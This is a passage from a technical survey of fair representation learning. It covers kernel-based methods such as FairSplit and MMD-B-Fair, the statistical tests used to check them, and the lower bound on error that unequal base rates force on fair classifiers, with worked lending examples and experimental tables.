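| Rule A (satisfies equalized odds) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Rule B (satisfies demographic parity) | 0 | 0.18 |

After reweighting, rule B approves 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 66 per cent of group 1, compared with 48 per cent of group 0.

The statistic is as easy to estimate as the MMD, and its sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. Ni and Huo also prove that when base rates differ, a representation that has a low value of the statistic and still predicts Y must have a parity gap, as rule A does. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

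A value of zero does not guarantee equalized odds, however, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a rule approves 80 per cent of repayers and 15 per cent of defaulters in group 0, and 70 and 30 per cent in group 1. After reweighting, it approves 54 per cent of both groups, so the statistic is zero even though repayers do worse and defaulters do better in group 1. Ni and Huo state that when Y and S are independent, driving the statistic to zero enforces both independence and equalized odds. The two coins are a counterexample, because Y and S are independent and the statistic is zero, but the gap in true positive rates is 1.

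Computing a separate distance for each value of Y, as U-FaTE does with its own measure, prevents this cancellation. It also leaves fewer samples for each distance. Women with high incomes make up less than 4 per cent of Adult, so a batch of 1,024 contains about 38 of them.

### FairSplit: a kernel penalty with a place to put S

A penalty on the whole code forces the encoder to destroy information about S, even though that information may be useful to the network during training. FairSplit, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, lets the encoder keep this information by dividing the code's dimensions into a Fair Space, which the classifier receives, and a Sensitive Space, which it does not. The idea comes from H-SPLID, an earlier method that uses HSIC to separate task-relevant features from irrelevant ones. Unlike VAE-based disentangling methods, FairSplit has no decoder or generative model.

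A mask b assigns each dimension j to the Fair Space (bⱼ = 1) or the Sensitive Space (bⱼ = 0). The training loss has three parts:

- **Task.** The classifier predicts Y from the Fair Space alone, with the usual log loss.
- **Compression.** In the Fair Space, people with the same Y should have similar codes. In the Sensitive Space, people with the same S should.
- **Dependence.** The loss adds ρ_f · HSIC(Fair Space, S) and subtracts ρ_s · HSIC(Sensitive Space, S). The encoder therefore removes S from one part of the code while concentrating it in the other.

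Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so each training step first updates the network with the mask fixed and then updates the mask with the codes fixed. For dimension j, let V_Y be the variation among people with the same Y and V_S the variation among people with the same S. If bⱼ may take any value between 0 and 1, the best choice minimises bⱼ²V_Y + (1 − bⱼ)²V_S. Setting the derivative to zero gives

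bⱼ = V_S / (V_Y + V_S).

A dimension with V_Y = 2 and V_S = 6 gets 0.75. FairSplit averages these values over many batches and rounds at 0.5, which sends this dimension to the Fair Space. In effect, the rule assigns each dimension by whether Y or S accounts for more of its variation.

The mask therefore sorts dimensions only roughly. A dimension that tracks Y closely and S slightly less closely goes to the Fair Space, and there will be many such dimensions when Y and S correlate. The mask also compares only averages, so it would not detect the toy pattern. The HSIC term, which uses a Gaussian kernel on the codes, is meant to remove the remaining information about S from the Fair Space.

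Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound on a version of the parity gap. It applies when the classifier is linear, with K output classes and no weight larger than B, and d is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space:

gap ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC(Fair Space, S).

The bound holds because a linear classifier's output is a weighted sum of the codes. Its covariance with S is therefore the same weighted sum of the codes' covariances with S, and the size of the weights limits how large that sum can be. The constant c depends on the groups' shares. For two groups it equals 1/(√2 · p₀p₁), which is 2.8 for equal groups and 14.9 with a 5 per cent minority. HSIC shrinks when one group is rare, and c exactly offsets this, so the same value of HSIC permits a much larger gap.

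The bound uses HSIC with linear kernels, unlike the training penalty, and it limits only the difference between the groups' average scores before any cut-off, not the difference in approval rates. For the toy representation with the linear score z, the bound is zero, but a cut-off at one half produces a parity gap of 0.5. On trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the gap in average scores on Adult and 2.4 times on CelebA. It was 14.3 times the gap on COMPAS, where there were four groups and the smallest had 5 per cent of the people.

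FairSplit also reduces the parity gap when the classifier is not linear. On CelebA, with "attractive" as Y and gender as S, a classifier with several layers had a parity gap of 53.7 points after ordinary training and 23.1 with FairSplit. With a linear classifier, FairSplit's gap was 18.3. A non-linear probe can still find information about S in the Fair Space, and the extra layers can exploit it.

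Shkabrii and colleagues removed the parts of the method in turn, on the same task, to find out which part produces its results. They measured accuracy as average precision, which summarises how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones at every cut-off. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Version | Average precision (%) | Parity gap (points) | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
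| ERM | 84.5 | 52.8 | 512 |
| HSIC penalty on the whole code, no split | 80.7 | 26.6 | 512 |
| Split, but no losses on the Sensitive Space | 80.1 | 22.2 | 391 |
| Full FairSplit | 80.4 | 18.3 | 334 |
| FairSplit without the HSIC penalty on the Fair Space | 82.9 | 51.7 | 25 |

The plain HSIC penalty accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and without it the gap is almost as large as under ERM. (In the last row, one of the five runs collapsed and gave everyone the same prediction.) Splitting the code reduces the gap by a further 8 points with almost no loss of precision. The variants ranked in the same order on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with three age bands as Y and three racial groups as S. The gap fell from 27.9 points to 17.8 with the penalty alone, 15.3 with the split and 12.6 with the full method, though the F1 score, another accuracy measure, dropped from 73.8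 to 70.4.

Shkabrii and colleagues link the gain from splitting to the √d in their bound. This can explain only part of the gain, since going from 512 to 334 dimensions lowers √d by 19 per cent. Their tests on Adult also show that a smaller code is not fairer just because it is smaller, since the gap under ERM was 19.8 points with 32 dimensions and 17.5 with 512.

For a trusted party, the more relevant test is whether the Fair Space protects against a classifier that someone else trains. Shkabrii and colleagues put a small trainable network on top of a frozen CLIP model and learned a Fair Space for predicting high cheekbones in CelebA. They then trained a new linear classifier on that space to predict whether the person was young, without using gender. Compared with the same procedure without FairSplit, the parity gap fell from 21.4 to 9.1 points and average precision fell from 96.5 to 93.1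 per cent.

The small-minority problem did not appear when one gender made up only 5 per cent of the CelebA training data and all settings stayed the same. FairSplit's gap was 18.2 points. It uses a normalised form of HSIC, which may help. But a competing method that applies HSIC to the predictions also avoided the problem, with a gap of 19.4 points, so normalisation is not the only possible explanation.

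The choice of kernel made more difference. Gaussian and Matérn kernels gave gaps of 18.3 and 18.6 points on CelebA, but the Laplacian kernel, which is also characteristic, gave 35.4 at the same penalty weight. With the Gaussian kernel, the gap stayed between 18.3 and 20.8 points for length-scales from 3 to 10 and rose to 24.7 at a length-scale of 2.

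## Minimising the power of a statistical test

A kernel distance has no natural scale. A squared MMD of 0.01 may be sampling noise in a batch of 64 people but a clear difference in a sample of 10,000. A statistical test turns the distance into a probability, called its power, which is how often the test would detect the difference in samples of a given size. MMD-B-Fair, Deka and Sutherland's method, trains an encoder to make this power low for the groups of S and high for the classes of Y.

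### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test takes a sample from each of two groups and tests the **null hypothesis** that both samples come from the same distribution. It computes a statistic, here the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a **threshold**.

Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so a test sometimes rejects a true null hypothesis. The probability of this is the **false alarm rate**. Researchers usually set it at 5 per cent, which determines the threshold for rejection. The **power** is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ.

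How large the statistic gets by chance depends on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of the codes. A permutation test estimates it by shuffling:

1. Pool the codes of both groups.
2. Divide the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes and compute the statistic.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Use as the threshold the value that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed.

In the toy representation with four people in each group, everyone in group 0 is at 0, while group 1 has two people at −1 and two at +1. With a Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, the statistic is 0.21. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and 14 of them (20 per cent) give 0.21 or more. Twelve of these put both people at −1 on one side and both people at +1 on the other. The test therefore does not reject, although the representation reveals everyone's group. With ten people in each group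 and the same pattern, only 0.3 per cent of the divisions give a statistic as high as the true division does, and the test rejects.

### Why power is easier to raise than to lower

Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, wanted to detect differences between real data and the output of a generative model, so they trained the kernel to make the test as powerful as possible. With m people in each group, the power is approximately

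Φ( MMD²/√Vₘ − c/(m√Vₘ) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Vₘ is the variance of the estimated squared MMD, and c is the threshold for m times that estimate. Because Vₘ shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the first term grows with √m and the second shrinks with 1/√m. With enough data the threshold term hardly matters, so Sutherland and colleagues dropped it and maximised the first term.

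In *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015) had already trained a network to generate samples on which a two-sample test fails to reject the null hypothesis. Their loss was the estimated MMD rather than the power of the test.

Anyone who wants to minimise power has to keep the threshold term. A squared MMD is never negative, so without that term the formula cannot give less than Φ(0) = 0.5, even for two identical groups. The correct answer for identical groups is the false alarm rate, 0.05. (An estimate from a batch can be slightly negative, which lets the estimated power dip just below 0.5.)

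One remedy is to estimate the threshold by permutation inside the training loop. Deka and Sutherland (2022), in *Learning Privacy-Preserving Deep Kernels with Known Demographics*, tried this on 3DShapes, a set of 480,000 synthetic images that vary in six factors such as shape and colour. They trained one kernel to distinguish shapes but not object colours, and another to distinguish sizes but not orientations. As a baseline, they applied an ordinary Gaussian kernel to the pixels. They then ran real tests with each kernel and also used it in a classifier:

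| Kernel | Attribute | Estimated power | Share of real tests that rejected | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trained kernel | Shape (target) | 1.00 | 72% | 89.5% |
| First trained kernel | Object colour (sensitive) | 0.41 | 5% | 50.6% |
| Second trained kernel | Size (target) | 1.00 | 83% | 91.7% |
| Second trained kernel | Orientation (sensitive) | 0.45 | 6% | 52.5% |
| Gaussian on pixels | Object colour | 0.50 | 100% | 95.0% |

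The trained kernels hid the sensitive attributes well, since real tests rejected at about the 5 per cent false alarm rate. Yet the estimated power never fell below 0.4. For the pixel kernel the estimate was 0.50, although every real test rejected. Such an estimate gives an encoder poor guidance about how much of S is left. The first kernel also lost the wall colour, which it was not meant to hide, and the classifier's accuracy on that attribute was 49 per cent.

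Deka and Sutherland (2023) trace the problem to estimating the threshold and the MMD from the same batch of codes. This makes the two estimates depend strongly on each other, and training rarely brought the estimated power for S below about 0.5. Using separate halves of the batch helped, but left half as much data for each estimate. Permutation also needs perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications as the MMD estimate alone.

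### The power of a block test

Deka and Sutherland avoid permutation by borrowing the formula of the test in *B-tests* (Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko, 2013). That test divides the sample into b blocks, each with B people from each group, computes the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD in each block, and averages the b estimates. When the groups are identical, the estimate from a single block has a complicated distribution. The average of many independent blocks is approximately normal whether or not the groups differ, so the threshold comes from a table of the normal distribution.

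The power follows in four steps. Let M be the average over the blocks and V the variance of a single block's estimate.

1. Each block's estimate has mean MMD² and variance V, so the average M has mean MMD² and variance V/b. By the central limit theorem, √b · (M − MMD²)/√V is approximately a standard normal variable.
2. If the groups are identical, MMD² is zero, and √b · M/√V is itself approximately standard normal. The test therefore rejects when √b · M/√V exceeds t, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the false alarm rate. For a rate of 5 per cent, t = 1.645.
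3. If the groups differ, subtract √b · MMD²/√V from both sides of this rule. The test rejects when √b · (M − MMD²)/√V exceeds t − √b · MMD²/√V.
4. The left side is the standard normal variable from step 1. Such a variable exceeds a number a with probability Φ(−a), so

power = Φ( √b · MMD²/√V − t ).

The quantity √b · MMD²/√V is the standardised signal, or the distance between the groups in units of its sampling error. The next table compares the test's power at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent with the value the formula would give without the threshold t.

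| Standardised signal | Power | Value without the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 1.645 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The threshold is now a constant, so nobody has to estimate it, and the formula stays valid when the groups are almost identical.

During training, Deka and Sutherland estimate the MMD and the variance from all n people in the batch from each group, then insert both estimates into the formula for the power that a block test would have. They do not actually divide the batch into blocks.

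For the variance, they pair the i-th person of group 0, with code xᵢ, with the i-th person of group 1, with code yᵢ, and define

hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).

Averaging hᵢⱼ over j gives the contribution of pair i to the distance. The estimate of V is four times the variance of these contributions, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero, all divided by B. Since V is proportional to 1/B, the signal depends only on the total number of people, b × B, and is proportional to its square root. Deka and Sutherland set both b and B to the square root of the total, but any other division would give the same signal.

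The size of the hypothetical test can therefore be chosen independently of the batch size. A batch of 32 can give a rough estimate of the power of a test on 2,000 people. But a very large test is a bad choice for training. Deka and Sutherland noted in 2022 that its power would stay at 1 after any small change to an imperfect encoder, so the encoder would get no gradient. The gradient also nearly vanishes at any test size when the signal is strong. The slope of the power curve is below one billionth at a signal of 8, compared with 0.4 at a signal of 1.645.

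Deka and Sutherland prove that their estimate converges to the true asymptotic power as the batch grows, for all kernels in a class at once. They also prove that no unbiased estimator of MMD²/√V exists. In 2022 they preferred an unbiased estimate of the variance, but in the 2023 experiments the simpler, biased one worked better.

### The training objective

If the only aim were low power for S, a kernel that gives every pair of people a similarity of 1 would be perfect. The objective therefore rewards high power for telling the two values of Y apart. The basic version looks for a kernel that minimises

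power(S) − power(Y).

Subtracting standardised signals instead of powers would not balance the two aims. Suppose the signal is 4 for Y and 3 for S. Raising the signal for Y to 5 would count as much as lowering the signal for S to 2. But the first change raises the power for Y only from 0.991 to 0.9996, while the second lowers the power for S from 0.91 to 0.64, which is about thirty times as large a change.

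A trusted party that releases Z needs more than one fair kernel, because users may apply any kernel they like to the codes. Ideally the encoder would solve

min over encoders of [ max over kernels of power(S) − max over kernels of power(Y) ].

The first inner maximum acts as an adversary, since it selects the kernel that best separates the groups. Deka and Sutherland could have trained this kernel in alternation with the encoder, as in the adversarial methods, but found a grid of Gaussian kernels with different length-scales sufficient.

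A single length-scale is not enough, because an encoder can lower the power by shrinking its codes, just as it can lower a plain MMD penalty. Suppose we test the toy representation using eight blocks with eight people from each group and a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1. When group 1 sits at −1 and +1, one block's estimate has mean 0.355 and standard deviation 0.082, which gives a signal of 12 and a power of almost 1. If the encoder moves group 1 to −0.1 and +0.1, the mean falls to 0.00007 and the standard deviation to 0.0019. The signal is then 0.11 and the power 0.06, close to the false alarm rate, although the code still reveals everyone's group. Adding a second kernel with ℓ = 0.1 restores the power to 1, but the encoder can still hide information at scales that the grid does not cover.

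The objective so far targets demographic parity, and it can be trained on separate samples, one labelled for S and the other for Y. It works badly when S and Y are strongly correlated. If nearly all repayers belong to group 0 and nearly all defaulters to group 1, comparing the groups and comparing the target classes involve almost the same two sets of people, so training pushes almost the same number both down and up. Deka and Sutherland's second version, which targets equalized odds, therefore compares the groups within each value of Y and adds the resulting powers.

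The last ingredient is an ordinary classification loss. High power for Y means only that the repayers as a whole differ from the defaulters as a whole. If a tenth of the repayers had a distinctive code and everybody else shared another, a test on a large sample would reject almost every time, but a classifier could identify only that tenth. The complete loss for equalized odds is

λₛ · Σ_y power(S within Y = y) − λₜ · power(Y) + λ_c · L(task),

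with the largest power over the grid in each term. Deka and Sutherland fixed λₜ and λ_c at 1 and trained models with seven values of λₛ, from 0 to 10,000.

### Which parts of the objective matter

An ablation study removes the parts of a method in turn to see what each one contributes. Deka and Sutherland did this for the equalized-odds version on Adult:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No classification loss | A classifier trained on the representation could not reach good accuracy |
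| No power term for Y | Accuracy held up; fairness was slightly worse among the most accurate models |
| No power term for Y, and the ratio MMD²/√V for S instead of its power | Perfectly fair, but predictions of Y were no better than random |

The first two rows weaken one argument for the method. Deka and Sutherland introduce power partly to put the two tests on the same scale, but the test for Y is nearly unnecessary once the model is trained with a classification loss.

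The third row is the main evidence for penalising power rather than the underlying distance. Deka and Sutherland report that penalising the ratio overwhelmed the classifier. A plausible explanation is that the ratio has no upper limit and its slope is the same however close the groups are. Power never exceeds 1, and at a signal of zero its slope is only a quarter of the slope's maximum value, so the pull on the encoder weakens as the groups become indistinguishable.

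This result covers only one form of the MMD on one dataset, and a smaller weight on the ratio might have restored the balance between fairness and accuracy. Other kernel penalties do not generally cause severe losses of accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, a plain MMD penalty on the hidden layer reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points.

### What a failure to reject proves

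Suppose a trusted party trains an encoder in this way, runs a two-sample test on the finished codes and finds no significant difference between the groups. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives two reasons why we can conclude little from such a result. A test may fail to reject only because it lacks power, and a test with a large enough sample will reject almost any null hypothesis, because no two real distributions are exactly equal.

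The first problem is serious at the sample sizes common in training. Suppose a user's classifier approves 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other. A test that compares the approval rates of 64 people from each group, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and the direction of the difference known in advance, has a power of 0.30, so it would miss this parity gap of ten percentage points about seven times out of ten. With 1,000 people from each group, it would almost never miss it.

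The kernel matters as much as the sample. Zaremba and colleagues compared two distributions that each consist of 25 clusters arranged in a grid. The clusters are round in one distribution and elongated in the other. They measured how many samples a test needs to keep both its false alarm rate and its rate of missed differences at 5 per cent:

| Test | Length-scale of the Gaussian kernel | Samples needed |
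|---|---|---|
| Whole sample, threshold by reshuffling | 1 | 190 |
| Blocks of √n, for a sample of size n | 1 | 886 |
| Blocks of 8 | 1 | 3,850 |
| Blocks of 2 | 1 | 26,400 |
| Blocks of any size | Median distance between points | More than 60,000 |

A length-scale of 1 roughly matches the width of a cluster. The median distance, a common default length-scale, reflects the size of the whole grid, and a kernel that wide blurs the shape of the clusters.

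The table also shows a weakness in MMD-B-Fair's choice of a block test, which needed more than four times as many samples as the test on the whole sample. An encoder that brings the power of a block test close to 5 per cent may therefore leave a difference that the stronger test would detect in the same data.

Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, describe an extreme case in which two normal variables are independent except that they share the same fifteenth decimal place. A test that uses ordinary distances would need an enormous number of samples to detect this dependence, but a function that extracts the fifteenth decimal place makes it obvious. An encoder could in principle store S in the same way, and no Gaussian kernel of ordinary width would detect it. A freshly trained probe has a better chance, and on Deka and Sutherland's finished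 codes, a test with a trained kernel was far more sensitive than a classifier.

Liu and Gandy address both of the problems they raise with an equivalence test, which reverses the roles of the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the groups differ by at least a chosen margin θ, measured for example by the MMD. Rejecting it is evidence that the groups are close, and the false alarm rate limits how often the test wrongly declares them close. A small sample no longer helps the trusted party, because the test cannot reject with too little data.

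They set the threshold in two ways. One uses a normal approximation and has high power, but with small margins it can lead to too many false findings of equivalence. The other uses the bootstrap, which reuses the sample to estimate how much the statistic varies. It controls this error better but has less power.

An equivalence test still depends on the kernel. The toy groups at 0 and ±0.1 have an MMD of 0.009 when ℓ = 1, so with enough data they would pass as equivalent at a margin of 0.05, even though a user could produce a parity gap of 1. Liu and Gandy do not discuss fairness, and a trusted party would have to work out what a margin in MMD means for approval rates.

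### Later work on power and conditional independence

Deka and Sutherland's method handles attributes with two values, and they suggest using HSIC to extend it to continuous ones such as age. Xu and colleagues worked out the power of an HSIC test, but in order to maximise it. They cite MMD-B-Fair on how hard the threshold is to estimate, and they checked whether including the threshold helps. With an approximation that avoids permutation, including it made little difference on easy problems and reduced the power of the trained tests on hard ones. Dropping the threshold therefore remains sensible for detecting dependence, but removing dependence still requires a substitute such as the block formula.

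Xu and colleagues also found that, for some tests built on estimates of mutual information, a permutation test was much more powerful than the formula for its power predicted. If an encoder were trained to lower the predicted power of such a test, the test could still detect S. They saw no such discrepancy for HSIC tests, which are closely related to the MMD tests in MMD-B-Fair.

Other recent kernel methods for fairness, such as FairSplit and the reweighted MMD of Ni and Huo, penalise a measure of dependence rather than the power of a test.

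Deka (2023), in *Kernel methods for invariant representation learning*, a thesis that includes MMD-B-Fair, takes this approach for continuous variables. The equalized-odds version of MMD-B-Fair compares groups within each value of Y, which is impractical when Y is a quantity such as income in dollars, because hardly any two people share a value. Deka's second method, CIRCE, first uses a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict kernel features of S from Y. The residuals are the part of S that Y does not explain, and the encoder learns codes that are independent of them. CIRCE needs only this one regression, which the trusted party can run before training, whereas earlier measures of conditional dependence needed several at every training step.

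## The error forced by unequal base rates

Disentangling, adversarial and kernel methods all lose accuracy when they push a representation towards independence from S. Better training can recover only part of that loss. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that when base rates differ, the error of any classifier with a small parity gap cannot fall below a certain minimum.

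### The bound and its proof

For every classifier,

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap.

The proof has two steps.

1. A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of its members whom the classifier approves and the share who are truly positive. If 60 of 100 applicants would repay and a lender approves 48, the lender has rejected at least 12 repayers. In symbols, |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) − P(Y = 1 | S = s)| ≤ P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = s).
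2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from group 0's base rate to its approval rate, plus the distance between the two approval rates, plus the distance from group 1's approval rate to its base rate. The distance between the approval rates is the parity gap, and step 1 limits each of the other two distances to that group's error rate. Subtracting the parity gap from both sides gives the bound.

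In the lending example, the base-rate gap is 0.30. Rule B has a parity gap of zero and gets 24 of 100 decisions wrong in each group, so its error rates sum to 0.48. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach the minimum of 0.30 in several ways:

| Approvals in each group | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 repayers rejected | none |
| 45 | 15 repayers rejected | 15 defaulters approved |
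| 60 | none | 30 defaulters approved |

The bound therefore cannot be improved, but it applies only to the sum of the two groups' error rates. All the error may fall on either group, and at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap.

The sum also ignores group sizes, which affect overall accuracy. Women make up about a third of Adult. Suppose a classifier with perfect knowledge of incomes had to reach exact parity. If it gave positive predictions to 31.0 per cent of each group, the men's base rate, all its errors would fall on women and its overall error would be 6.4 per cent. If it gave them to 11.3 per cent, the women's base rate, all its errors would fall on men and its overall error would be 13.3 per cent. A developer who wants parity at the highest overall accuracy therefore has a reason to put the errors on the smaller group.

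Random decisions cannot beat the bound, because step 1 also holds for average approval rates, but they can help a classifier get closer to it. If Z takes only two values, a fixed rule can reach only a few approval rates, while a lottery among people with the same code can reach any rate. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) studies how much randomisation can help fair classifiers and fair representations.

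### The same limit for every method

The proof uses only approval rates, base rates and errors, so it holds however the encoder was trained, and even if there is no encoder. It covers a latent code with S deleted, a code trained against an adversary, a code with a kernel penalty, and a logistic regression on the raw records.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that the bound holds when the parity gap is replaced by the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, because that distance limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses Z. If a trusted party reduced the distance to 0.05 on Adult, anyone predicting income from Z would have error rates for men and women that sum to at least 14.7 points. There would be no such minimum for a target that is equally common among men and women, because the base-rate gap depends on the target, not the representation.

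Shkabrii and colleagues' results for their method, FairSplit, and its competitors show how large the minimum error is in practice. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset and base-rate gap | Method | Parity gap | Minimum sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA ("attractive"), 40.0 | ERM | 52.8 | 0 |
| | Adversarial training | 45.9 | 0 |
| | MMD-B-Fair | 37.1 | 2.9 |
| | FairSplit | 18.3 | 21.7 |
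| Adult, 19.8 | ERM | 19.4 | 0.4 |
| | Adversarial training | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| | MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 | 16.1 |
| | FairSplit | 1.0 | 18.8 |

With FairSplit's parity gap on Adult, at least one sex must have an error rate of 9.4 per cent or more, however good the encoder is.

Zhao and Gordon compared the minimum with real errors by training a network on Adult against an adversary of increasing weight. They report the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them, which together give each group's rate:

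| Adversary's weight | Parity gap | Minimum sum | Actual sum | Men's error | Women's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |

The actual sum is far above the minimum throughout, because census records do not fully determine income. A weight of 5 could therefore remove five sixths of the parity gap while adding only 2 points to the sum. Raising the weight to 50 removed a further 0.4 points of the gap but added 6.5 points of error. The minimum rose by only 0.4 points in that step, so the bound does not explain the jump. The heavily weighted adversary probably destroyed information about income that the encoder could have kept without widening the parity gap.

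The difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points. Zhao and Gordon prove that this difference is at most the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Independence removes only the distance, and when base rates differ, it also guarantees some disagreement. If Z has the same distribution in both groups and determines Y within each group, the two best rules must approve different shares of that distribution, so they disagree on a share at least as large as the base-rate gap.

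### Parity gaps larger than the base-rate gap

When the parity gap exceeds the base-rate gap, the right side of the bound is negative. Error rates are never negative, so the bound places no constraint on the classifier in this case.

On CelebA, for example, the share of people labelled attractive differs by 40.0 points between women and men, but the ordinary network exaggerates this gap to 52.8 points in its predictions. Narrowing the gap to 40.0 points moves the approval rates closer to the true rates, so it need not cause any errors and may correct some. Adversarial training narrowed it to 45.9 points with an average precision of 84.9 per cent, compared with 84.5 for the ordinary network. Below 40.0 points, at least one group's approval rate must differ from its base rate, which forces errors.

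Shkabrii and colleagues tested the effect of the base-rate gap by varying it alone. As they raised it from 5 to 45 points, FairSplit's loss in average precision grew from 0.9 to 6.7 points. This agrees with the bound but does not test it directly, because the bound concerns error rates, not average precision.

A classifier with a large parity gap can still be inaccurate. For example, a lender could approve 60 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1, matching both base rates, but choose the wrong people.

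### Independence within each target class

The bound does not apply to a representation built for equalized odds, which has to be independent of S only among people with the same value of Y. CFAIR, for example, trains a separate adversary for each target class. The simplest such representation is Z = Y, which has the same distribution in both groups among repayers, and also among defaulters, and allows perfect predictions. Zhou and colleagues point out that full independence makes perfect prediction impossible when Y depends on S, because some of the information about Y is also information about S.

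The escape works because such a representation leaves a parity gap. As the lending example showed, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a parity gap equal to the base-rate gap times the difference between its true and false positive rates. Substituting this into the bound gives

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ base-rate gap × (1 − |TPR − FPR|),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a perfect classifier, TPR is 1 and FPR is 0, so the minimum error is zero and the parity gap equals the base-rate gap.

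The parity gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap. Zhao and colleagues describe this as achieving equalized odds without adding to the disparity already in the labels. A trusted party that wants demographic parity will be less satisfied, because the parity gap grows as the classifier improves. On Adult, where the base-rate gap is 19.7 points, a classifier with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05 would have a parity gap of (0.60 − 0.05) × 19.7 = 10.8 points.

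Escaping the bound only makes zero error possible, so Zhao and colleagues add an upper limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates. Each group's error rate is a weighted average of the false positive and false negative rates, which both groups now share. The sum is therefore at most twice the total of the false positive and false negative rates. Rule A's false positive and false negative rates are both 0.20, so its limit is 0.80, and its actual sum is 0.40.

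In their experiments on COMPAS, every fair method lost accuracy as the weight on fairness grew, including CFAIR, which targets equalized odds. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), which introduced CIRCE, notes that conditioning on Y also requires large samples because it splits the data.

### Levelling down and biased labels

In the table of approvals above, the lender who approves 30 people from each group reaches perfect parity by rejecting 30 repayers from group 0, and nobody in group 1 gains. Philosophers call this levelling down, and object that equality has little value if it only makes some people worse off.

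Fair training can do something similar. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment with the heaviest adversary, the error rate rose by 4.1 points for men and 4.4 points for women, so the smaller parity gap came with less accurate predictions for both sexes. The equalized-odds experiment of Zhang and colleagues nearly closed the gap in false negative rates between men and women, mainly by missing more high-earning men. The usual way of reporting results can hide this. Shkabrii and colleagues compare only models that keep at least 95 per cent of ERM's average precision, which rules out large overall losses, but an average over everyone does not show which group's predictions got worse.

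A higher error rate does not always mean that a group is worse off. Replacing rule A with rule B raises group 1's error rate from 0.20 to 0.24, but the number of its repayers who get a loan rises from 24 to 27. Group 0's approved repayers fall from 48 to 42. People who think group 1 has a claim to more loans may accept this transfer between the groups. Rule B also approves seven more defaulters in group 1, who may or may not benefit from their loans.

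Another reply is that errors are a poor measure of harm when the labels are biased, because the bound counts any disagreement with the recorded Y as an error. Suppose that 45 of the 100 people in each group would really repay, but the records wrongly list 15 defaulters in group 0 as repayers and 15 repayers in group 1 as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 0.60 and 0.30. A lender who approves exactly the 45 true repayers in each group makes no real mistakes, yet disagrees with the records about 15 people in each group. The measured error rates sum to 0.30, the minimum the bound allows, entirely because of the wrong labels.

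Shkabrii and colleagues use this argument to justify giving up some accuracy, since a model that perfectly reproduces biased labels is accurate but unfair. *Provably Fair Representations* makes the related point that measures such as demographic parity, which do not depend on past decisions, may be more suitable when those decisions are biased.

The reply depends on evidence from outside the data, because the lender's records would look the same whether the groups repay at different rates or someone recorded their repayments wrongly. On Heritage Health, where S is age and Y reflects serious illness, older patients are in fact ill more often, and a parity rule would direct care away from people who need it. Parity also corrects only the number of approvals. A model trained on the faulty records cannot identify the 15 repayers in group 1 whom the records list as defaulters, so it may give the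 extra approvals to other people.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) take the opposite position in *Impossibility results for fair representations* and treat perfectly accurate decisions as fair. Their example, a court that convicts every criminal and nobody else, is persuasive because it assumes the court knows who is guilty. Much of the dispute between parity and equalized odds is about how closely the recorded Y matches the truth.

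### Representations for unknown tasks

A trusted party that releases Z to many users faces further limits. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, compare this arrangement with a single trusted organisation that has the original data and makes fair decisions directly. They call the difference between the best results of the two arrangements the cost of mistrust. The benefit of cleaning the data is that it restricts users who want to discriminate, but it places the same restrictions on everyone else.

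*Provably Fair Representations*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows where the cost arises. They score a decision rule by its errors on Y minus λ times its errors as a predictor of S, so that a lower score is better. With the original data, the best rule approves a person x when

P(Y = 1 | x) − c_Y > λ (P(S = 1 | x) − c_S),

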